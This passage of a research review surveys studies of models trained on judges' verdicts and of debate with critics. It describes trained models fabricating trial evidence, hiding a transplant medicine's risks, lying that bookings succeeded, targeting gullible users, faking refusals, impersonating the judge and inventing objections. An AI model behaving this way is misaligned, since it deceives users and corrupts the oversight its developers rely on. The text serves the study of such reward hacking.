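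School arithmetic avoids the problem of missing text because the question contains everything the model needs. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write four answers to each problem and judge them without seeing the correct one. Zhou then trained the model on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou replaced the model's verdicts with the answer key and kept everything else the same, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three points.

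Zhou also works out how wide that gap can get. Write a for the share of answers that are right, f for the false-positive rate, and m for the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·m

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because f can't exceed 1. A model that is right 20% of the time can have up to 80 points of undeserved approval, while one that is right 84% of the time can have at most 16, so the danger is greatest on problems the trainee mostly gets wrong. Zhou produced the large gap by making the model answer without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. When the model was allowed to reason, its accuracy was 84% before training and the gap afterwards was about 9 points.

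Even then, the effect doesn't always appear. In five runs with Google's Gemma model, acceptance of wrong answers rose sharply in three and not at all in two. The effect can also appear without training. When Zhou let a judge pick its favourite from 16 candidate programs instead of giving it only one, the programs' real pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%, but the gap between the judge's approval and that pass rate grew from 20 points to 59. WebGPT picked its answers in much the same way.

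### What the models learned to write

In the reading task, Wen and colleagues' original model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments stayed consistent. It had always invented evidence, but now the invented evidence was relevant, and it chose fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running their own tests. One of these programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

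These are selected examples. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, counted tactics systematically. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and gets a fixed list of evidence. A second model plays the juror. The prosecutor argues for conviction in three rounds, and after each one the juror states a probability that she would convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward is

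final probability − initial probability

This is consultancy, since the prosecutor can't choose which side to argue. The reward doesn't depend on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the prosecutor's claims appear in the record.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B on 1,121 cases for 100 steps and tested them on another 100 cases. A stubborn juror starts at 10%, so the highest possible shift was 0.90. Against this juror, both models reached an average shift of 0.86 after training, up from 0.49 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The habit of fabricating claims also carried over to settings the models had not trained on, where they had to interest a buyer in a house or give nutrition advice.

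Training with the stubborn juror, who is more sceptical, made the prosecutor invent more evidence. Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training with a neutral juror, who starts at 50%, and in nearly all games after training with the stubborn one. By contrast, a stricter rater approved fewer wrong answers in the economists' example, where the prosecutor had to report real investigations.

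To see which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues had an auditor model label 8,800 games for 42 strategies, 31 of them acceptable and 11 "misaligned". They then measured how strongly each strategy went with the juror's final belief, after allowing for differences between cases, prompts and prosecutor models. Misrepresenting the evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change her belief had some of the strongest associations, and training amplified the same three. But logical argument also went with larger shifts, as did anchoring, which counts as acceptable on their list. The reward left room for honest persuasion and gave no preference to it. (These are correlations, so a tactic may score well partly because it appears alongside others that work.)

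A fabricated claim can be a lie or a mistake, but the prosecutor earns the same reward either way because the juror hears the same false claim. Wei and colleagues collected fabrications from three stages of training and asked the models whether each one was true. They asked once outside the trial, with the case file, and once in the middle of it, where a judge interrupts and requires a truthful answer. Models from later in training accepted more of the same fabrications as true, and all the models accepted more during the trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is hallucination, meaning that the model mistakes its own invention for evidence. However, the test contained only fabricated claims, so a model that had merely become more inclined to answer "true" would have produced the same result.

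The list of misaligned strategies has no separate entry for leaving out contrary evidence, which was the defect in the kidney briefing. Omission does appear in an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated user ratings, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down in a chatbot. Other models played the users, following prompts that led them to reward harmful answers in certain situations.

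In one type of conversation, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping a dose of medicine after an organ transplant. If she does it, the simulation gives her a good experience and she rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In another type, the user asks for a booking and can't see that the booking tool has failed. The model learned to tell her the booking had worked, or to raise doubts about whether she wanted to go.

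In a third type of experiment, which resembles therapy, Williams and colleagues varied how many users would reward bad advice. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to target them. It had a note on each user's history and character, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in users whose notes made them sound gullible while advising the others sensibly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change, because those tests contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

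Williams and colleagues acknowledge that paid raters are harder to target, because a model generally knows nothing about the person who will grade it. An assistant that talks with the rater before she decides could learn about her. In follow-up runs where half of the users were exploitable, the model could sometimes learn to tell them from the others using only a second exchange of messages. The simulation can't show how many real people would reward such answers, but it does show that the number may not have to be large. A developer who looks only at average ratings would be unlikely to notice.

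### Stronger judges

A developer whose model learns to fool one judge might switch to a better judge or use several. Zhou tested this by showing the arithmetic answers to models that had played no part in the training. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers written before the last round of training and 57% of those written after it. The rate rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen model more than three times the trainee's size. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed, up from 44%.

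Using the unanimous verdict as the reward made the problem worse. The three judges together went from accepting 41% of the wrong answers to 73%, and the larger Qwen judge, which had no part in the reward, went from 56% to 85%. Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so training that makes wrong answers look more plausible fools them all. If human raters share a sense of what sounds plausible, adding more of them might not help much either, though Zhou tested only models.

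Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason at length before scoring with judges that score immediately. Their tasks were open-ended instructions with no answer key, so they used the scores of a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. They trained small judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, trained other models to get high scores from the small judges, and then had the larger model evaluate those models' responses.

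With judges that scored immediately, without reasoning, the trained models ended up near the maximum score from the small judge while their score from the large one fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned, both scores rose together, but the models were tricking the judges. Asked for a 350-word essay on good habits, one trained model refused, cited a made-up platform policy against writing essays, marked the end of its response, and then added a note praising the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues found this pattern consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected. When they rewrote the large judge's instructions to warn it against the trick, it still gave high scores.

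The trick also worked on a judge that was not part of the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the essay-refusing model won about 90% of its comparisons with the baseline, which put it ahead of several much stronger models. A version trained on pairwise comparisons did nearly as well on the benchmark's hard prompts.

A person would see at once that the essay is missing, as the researchers did when they looked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about persuading people, and is more relevant to using a strong model in place of an answer key. If Liu and colleagues had looked only at the large model's scores, they would have reported that reasoning judges solve the problem.

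Their figures also show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first, using grading rubrics written by the large model, agreed with the large model slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned (89.7 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the large model gave low scores to answers from training against the 14-billion-parameter judge and high scores to answers from training against the smaller one. Training can push a model toward answers that the judge gets wrong, and a fixed set doesn't test for this because none of its answers were written to exploit the judge. Testing human raters on a sample of ordinary answers probably has the same limitation.

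In Zhou's experiments, a judge told to recompute the answer still had a false-positive rate of 72%. Requiring it to write down its own solution before comparing it with the candidate reduced the rate to 1%, even though it could still see the candidate. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate and its verdict served as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that either match or don't. On programming tasks, it made the smallest judge slightly worse. A rater can write down her own view on the kidney before she reads the briefing, but a trainee isn't wrong just because it disagrees with her.

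### Penalties and filters

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the prosecutor's use of misaligned strategies. Listing the acceptable and forbidden strategies in its instructions reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning the models on clean example arguments reduced it by between 16% and 45%. Much of this reduction disappeared once training on the juror's belief began. The models sometimes listed a strategy as forbidden in their written reasoning just before using it in the argument.

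A penalty had a more lasting effect. It subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a game, equivalent to 30 percentage points of the juror's belief. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. However, the shift in the juror's belief grew by only 27% and 26%, whereas training on belief alone, which started without the strategy list, had raised it by about 76% and 132% in half as many steps. The best compromise combined the penalty with clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. Misaligned strategies then fell by 72% and 61%, and the shift grew by 31% and 49%.

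The penalty mainly reduced coercion, such as pressing the juror to update her belief. Distortion, which includes fabrication, was harder to remove. This may be partly because the formula penalises each type of strategy only once per game, so six fabrications bring the same penalty as one. Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutor to recognise fabricated claims. It learned to do this almost perfectly but still used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

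Whether lost persuasiveness is a drawback depends on the use. A developer building a negotiator may regret it. In assisted rating, the assistant should still change raters' beliefs when the evidence justifies it, and only then. The belief shift can't measure this, because the prosecutor argues for conviction in every case, including those where an honest account of the evidence should lead to an acquittal.

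The measurement also has a weak point, because a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror, audits the arguments and supplies the penalties. If the prosecutor found a tactic that persuaded this model but that the model didn't recognise as misaligned, the tactic would earn reward and would not be counted.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini screen conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot trained on them. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed. They also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations but improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, making it look safer than it was.

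### Human raters and moral questions

The five studies differ in who stood in for the rater and in what the researchers could check.

| Study | Source of the reward | Who or what judged the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models that learned from human verdicts; two easy tests for programs | Recruited people, checked against an answer key |
| Williams and colleagues | Models playing users | A model, and statistics from the simulation |
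| Wei and colleagues | A model playing a juror | A model, comparing claims with the trial record |
| Zhou | The trainee's own verdicts, or those of other models | An answer key |
| Liu and colleagues | Small judge models | A larger model, and the researchers' reading of 100 outputs |

None of these experiments had people rate answers while the model was training. Human raters could be harder or easier to exploit than a reward model or a simulated juror. Those keep the same weaknesses throughout training, so the model has time to learn to exploit them. People may notice a trick after seeing it repeatedly and mark it down, but they also get tired, and a model can exploit weaknesses in them that no simulation includes. Researchers have separately studied how easily an assistant's arguments sway human raters, without any training of this kind.

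The five experiments also do not test whether raters end up better informed about a moral question that has no answer key. The political conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiment come closest. In one, a user asks whether violence is sometimes necessary to change society, and the trained model agrees enthusiastically and praises Stalin. But the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward agreement, and they measured how far the model went along with the user's opinion, so the result is evidence of sycophancy. It does not show what a model would do with an undecided rater who wants to hear the arguments.

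The false-positive rates reported for the reading, programming and arithmetic tasks can't be measured on a question where nobody can say which answers are wrong. Wei and colleagues' method is easier to apply to such a question, because they needed to know only what the trial record contained, not who was guilty. A developer could similarly check a briefing on the kidney against the survival data and the statutes. This would catch invented figures but would miss the one-sided briefing, because every sentence in it was true.

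## Experiments that train a critic on the judge's verdict

In the experiments described so far, nobody argued against the model that wrote the answer. A developer can add a critic to do this and train it on the same verdict. The critic then has as strong an incentive to persuade the judge as the model does, but in the opposite direction. Researchers can use problems with an answer key to measure whether hearing both sides makes the judge more or less accurate.

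Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran such a test at Google DeepMind and reported it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on ratings from a model instead of a person.

### One model in two roles

The task was to solve competition mathematics problems similar to those of the AIME, an American contest for school students. The trainee, here called the solver, reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the problem and the written solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique. The judge sees everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct.

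The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts that accept the solution, and the critic's is the remaining share, so one can gain only if the other loses. For example, when six of the eight verdicts accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The solver and the critic are the same model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions. Training updates a single set of weights using rounds from both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights never change. Working alone, the judge solves about 67% of the problems held out of training. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so the judge ends up grading a model that is better at mathematics than it is. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in one comparison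 run that rewarded the solver directly for being right.

### What the critic added

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with the answer key raised peak accuracy by 4.7 points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.1. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The gain is small, and the 45% figure depends on a single run with the answer key, compared with three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers put the probability that the critic improves peak accuracy above 99%, but say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

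The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with a critic its accuracy levelled off and stayed there.

To track how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the answer key perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Write TP and FP for the right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the wrong and right solutions that it rejects. Then

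MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC is more useful here than the judge's accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 73 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of them along with 10 of the 27 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 82% and its MCC is 0.53. If the solver then becomes more convincing, and the judge accepts 70 right solutions and 22 wrong ones, its accuracy drops only to 75%, but its MCC falls to 0.24. The share of solutions it accepts rises from 75% to 92%. In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

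### How the solver behaved without a critic

Without a critic, the solver learned to add remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary opponent, as though someone had already approved its work. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, took unsound shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

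In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many orders the remaining letters could be typed in. The solver reasoned that any combination of the first seven letters might remain and that letter 9 would always come next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. Counting those cases gives 704. The solver then wrote that an imaginary critic found no flaws and that the judge followed each step with ease, and added "Easy win." The judge accepted the answer and called the reasoning sound.

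A human rater would probably notice self-praise in a solution. The false assumption about letter 9 is more relevant to human rating, because a person could miss it too.

The researchers tried two simpler remedies, and both failed. In one, they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, as developers do when they collect human comparisons. The solver learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, they required the solver to lay out its work in short numbered steps, but its accuracy peaked lower and later fell more sharply.

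Kenton and colleagues also found that tricks for exploiting the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the solver trained on correct answers did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. This gap widened much less for solvers trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay the same from problem to problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn to exploit a judge on questions with an answer key and then do the same on moral questions.

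### What the critic learned to write

When a critic read its work, the solver no longer impersonated the judge in this way, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic developed a habit of pointing out steps the solver really had skipped, which the judge found convincing. It also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

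By default, the critic's instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and criticising only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. The reward explains this shift. The critic gets nothing if it confirms a correct solution and all eight verdicts accept it, but it gets 0.25 if it raises a trivial ambiguity and two verdicts turn against the solution. In other runs, the critic was told to present the strongest evidence against the solution and ended up behaving the same way. A developer therefore can't rely on instructions to keep a critic honest if its reward comes only from rejections.

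Sometimes the critic was right and useful. In one problem, the solver found a lower bound for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in a few sentences why it couldn't, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. In another problem, the solver correctly found both values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence, but the critic wrongly accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

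That judge could do much of the mathematics itself. Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge, which couldn't reason in private and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. This judge was easily swayed, and the critic mostly bluffed against it. The critic invented quotations from the solver's text, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes.

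Giving the solver an extra turn to answer the critique helped the weakened judge. The judge's verdicts were more reliable, and the solver was almost as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and a single critique. But the solver also used its extra turn to write in capitals and make accusations. With the ordinary judge, the extra turn made no difference.

All these results depend on limiting the critic's length. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced its reward when it went over. Even at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the solver's accuracy held. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate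 training would probably produce a critic that fools the judge by default.

They acknowledge that a short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. This could be a bigger problem on a moral question. One sentence can identify a mistake in algebra, but a critic that opposes "yes, the hospital may prefer the younger patient" would have to explain the statutes, the ethics committee's position and the benefit of transplants to older patients. The 100-word limit prevents verbosity, but it would also force the critic to leave most of this out.

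### Why accuracy can rise while the critic misleads

The solver can improve even when the critic is often dishonest, because training pushes the solver towards right solutions to the extent that the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Suppose that, without a critic, the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones, a difference of 20 points. A critic then raises a mixture of real and invented objections, and acceptance falls to 60% for right solutions and 20% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects more right solutions, but the difference has doubled to 40 points, so the solver has a stronger incentive to be right.

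Invented objections that work equally well against right and wrong solutions lower both rates and leave the difference unchanged. They do damage when they succeed almost every time, because both rates then approach zero and the difference disappears. This may be what happened in the runs without a word limit. (Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge's performance stable, so this is only a possible explanation.)

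In one test, the researchers instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge by attacking right solutions and defending wrong ones. Throughout training, the critic claimed to find errors that didn't exist, and the judge accepted these claims. The judge's verdicts became less accurate than with an ordinary critic, but the solver reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that the solver could improve when the judge did not. They trained a Qwen model as both solver and critic on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge came to reject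 more of the correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems. Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to make room for improvement. Both experiments show that a critic can help the solver, but their results differ on whether it protects the judge.

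### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, argue that the critic's conduct mostly doesn't matter, because the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critique and everything after it. The critic exists to make the training reward more accurate. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty, and say that a critic that lies is still doing its job.

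The researchers are less satisfied with the lawyer they trained. The transcripts contained many "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge", including demands to reject a solution because of an irrefutable flaw. The researchers also worry that the word limit suppresses some substantive criticism.

The defence is reasonable for mathematics, where a wrong final answer nearly always has an error behind it, so a critic looking for errors has more to find than in a right answer. On the kidney question, a critic can use the statutes to attack "yes" and the survival figures to attack "no". If raters accept one answer more often after hearing the critic, they may already have leaned that way, or the objection to the other answer may be easier to state in 100 words. Training would then favour whichever answer is harder to attack, which could be one that commits to very little. Kenton and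 colleagues warn that without an objective truth to refer to, a judge may find it much harder to distinguish sound reasoning from persuasive or sycophantic arguments.

Discarding the critique also ignores the effect on a human rater of reading it. An invented quotation doesn't change a frozen judge model, but a person may remember it when she grades the next answer, and her moral views may shift as well. This problem arises less in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's plan, where a model does the judging and people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. It would arise for any developer who gave their critic to human raters.

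They use debate partly because they worry that rewarding bad behaviour during training could make a model misbehave more generally. For example, a coding agent that learns to alter its tests might go on to break other rules. Their critic could create the same risk, because it earns reward for fabrications and shares its weights with the solver that the developer will release. Nobody knows yet whether the habit spreads from the critic to the solver, and Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and sycophancy to future work. Giving the two roles separate weights would reduce the risk but double the memory needed to store them.

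A critic has one clear advantage on moral questions, because it gains by supplying the facts that a trainee arguing for itself would leave out. The rater hears considerations from both sides, although neither side has any reason to tell her how much weight to give them.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on questions without an answer key by using a more powerful model in place of the key. However, Liu and colleagues' model, which refused to write essays, fooled a large judge used in this way.

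### Whether the critic needs training

If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, a developer could get criticism without rewarding any model for misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics in preliminary runs and found them no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. This result is plausible because a solver can adapt to a frozen critic's habits, but they haven't studied it in as much detail as their main experiment.

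Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), writing for the research group Arcadia Alignment in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, reached a different result by a different method. They didn't change any weights. For each problem, they had a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments) write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker model scored every pair. They could then calculate what would happen if the solver picked its best of several attempts, and if the critic did the same. When the solver samples n times, with repeats possible, from a pool of N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, the solution ranked k from the bottom comes out with probability

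(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. The same formula with the ranking reversed describes a critic that picks its most damaging critique.

The experiments used 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. When the solver optimised for the judge's approval alone, its accuracy fell on programming and rose by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding an unoptimised critic generally raised accuracy and removed the fall in programming. Letting the critic choose its most damaging critique made no measurable difference in any area. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

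On this evidence, reading a critique helps, but rewarding the critic for winning adds nothing. The conflict with Kenton and colleagues' results on frozen critics may come from differences in how strongly each solver was optimised to exploit the judge. Picking the best of ten outputs can find only what a model already writes fairly often, while long training can make a rare behaviour, such as impersonating the judge, universal. Arcadia Alignment makes a similar point about its method, and says that its results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, since noise would hide small effects.

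In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also tested models without training them, and asked when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. Their critic had no assigned side and could agree or disagree with the solution. They compared this setup with self-argument, where no one replies to the solver. The tasks were programming and visual puzzles. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

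The critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where it helped, the false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Self-argument made judges more likely to agree with the solver, whether the solver was right or wrong.

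Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in all three successes and in neither failure. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed from one failed pairing, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% of those reached with one. Because they had only five pairings, they present the conditions as a hypothesis.

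They recommend testing for both conditions before relying on a critic. A developer who uses human raters could check whether the raters still look things up after reading a critique on the kidney question. Checking whether the critic recognises a wrong moral answer better than the raters do would require an answer key.

Their untrained critics, unlike the trained ones, erred mostly by approving bad answers and seldom invented objections. Kenton and colleagues' critic also conceded often at first and only later learned to object to almost everything.

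A developer with an answer key could instead reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that means supporting the solution or attacking it. This would directly reward informing the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried this on solutions from a frozen solver. When the critic only had to say whether each solution was right, it learned to do so fairly well. When it had to bring the judge to the right verdict, it improved slowly, although it had quickly learned to attack when rewarded for winning. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

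### Persuasion as a training goal

Some researchers argue that optimising for persuasion can help judges find the truth. The best-known evidence is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024). Two debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only the debate. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them write several versions of each argument and kept the most convincing. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

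When two copies of the same model argue for opposite answers, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates won by the side with the right answer. More persuasive debaters raise accuracy only if persuasion helps that side more than the other. The story gives that side better evidence to quote, and a judge who hasn't read the story needs that evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage weakens when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from giving the judge evidence rather than from helping the judge weigh it. A rater who doesn't know the survival figures resembles the judge without the story, so debate may help her learn them. It may help less once she knows the facts and still has to decide what is fair.

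Khan and colleagues selected arguments without training the debaters. Earlier attempts to train debaters to win had shown no significant gain in judge accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters to win against copies of themselves and found that judges became more accurate. Kenton and colleagues point out that these debaters had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. The experiment therefore tested whether debate helps a judge choose between two given answers, not whether it teaches a model to give correct answers.

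Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared persuasion with truth as a goal, using the same debate format for both. They started with 35 short instructions for debaters, such as using statistics, flattering the opponent or inventing data, and sorted them into seven families. Over 20 generations, they discarded the weaker half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. In one version of the experiment they favoured instructions that won debates, and in the other they favoured pairs of instructions that together led the judge to the correct answer. They did not change the models' weights.

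The main measure was the gap between accuracy on the questions used for selection and accuracy on new ones. This gap was up to 13.94 percentage points smaller for instructions selected for persuasion than for those selected for truth, and their accuracy on new questions was often as good or better. But a small gap can partly reflect lower accuracy on the original questions, where selection for truth often did better. The benefit was clearest with only a few questions to select on. With 100 questions and a medium-sized model, selection for truth had a slight advantage.

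Reedi and colleagues also report that more persuasive instructions led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.89 in one test on ten questions. That test covered all seven families, including one that the researchers had deliberately kept incompetent, so part of the correlation may only reflect that bad debaters lose and also give judges little useful information. In a larger run, the strategies based on rationality led for most of the experiment, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deception.

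All these experiments used questions with right answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used moral dilemmas and other disputed questions instead. The researchers asked four models each question several times, rewording it, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its view. The models then debated these questions with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Before some debates, a model read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with its view, and could then choose which side to defend.

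The models often switched to the side that the described judge would prefer, but rarely abandoned their own view when they were given no description. They were sycophantic before any argument had begun, and without having been trained for these debates. This undermines the hope that a model free to choose its side will choose the one it has most reason to think right.

The models nevertheless won more often when they argued for their own original view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation may be that the debaters' views often matched the judge's. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question whoever argued for it, in 78 to 86% of its verdicts on average, depending on the format. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge and the debaters share many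 opinions, as models with similar training might, a debater that defends its own view will often be defending the judge's view too.

The quality of the arguments doesn't explain the wins either. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched their author's view, it generally rated those against that view as clearer and more relevant. The judge also favoured the second speaker in all but one of the match-ups where the debaters took turns. A critic that always replies to the trainee's answer would have the same advantage on a moral question, whatever the merits of its case.

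Carro and colleagues used no human judges, although *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tried debate with people on disputed factual claims. If human raters also reach the same moral verdict whoever argues for it, a model they reward in training will mainly learn the opinions they already hold.

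## Studies of human raters who receive AI assistance

Most judges in the training experiments were models. Other studies give human raters an AI assistant and compare their verdicts with an answer key, without training a model on those verdicts. These studies should count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, because an assistant that corrects twenty raters and misleads twenty others leaves average accuracy unchanged.

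### Critiques that found flaws and lowered ratings

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries. The model learned both tasks by imitating examples that labelers had written. The researchers then asked labelers to find as many flaws as they could in a summary, either alone or while seeing up to eight of the model's critiques.

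Labelers with assistance found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. When the model had written the summary, assisted labelers found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted labelers. They also rated these summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

A lower rating is more accurate only if the flaws are real. The model had to produce critiques even for a perfect summary, and labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted from it. As a check, the researchers had some labelers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it. The labelers who wrote these summaries also judged whether each critique was valid, accepting 71% of those written with assistance and 73% of those written without it.

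With assistance, labelers wrote more critiques, but the share that were valid hardly changed. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The assistance made labelers more thorough, but no better at telling real flaws from spurious ones.

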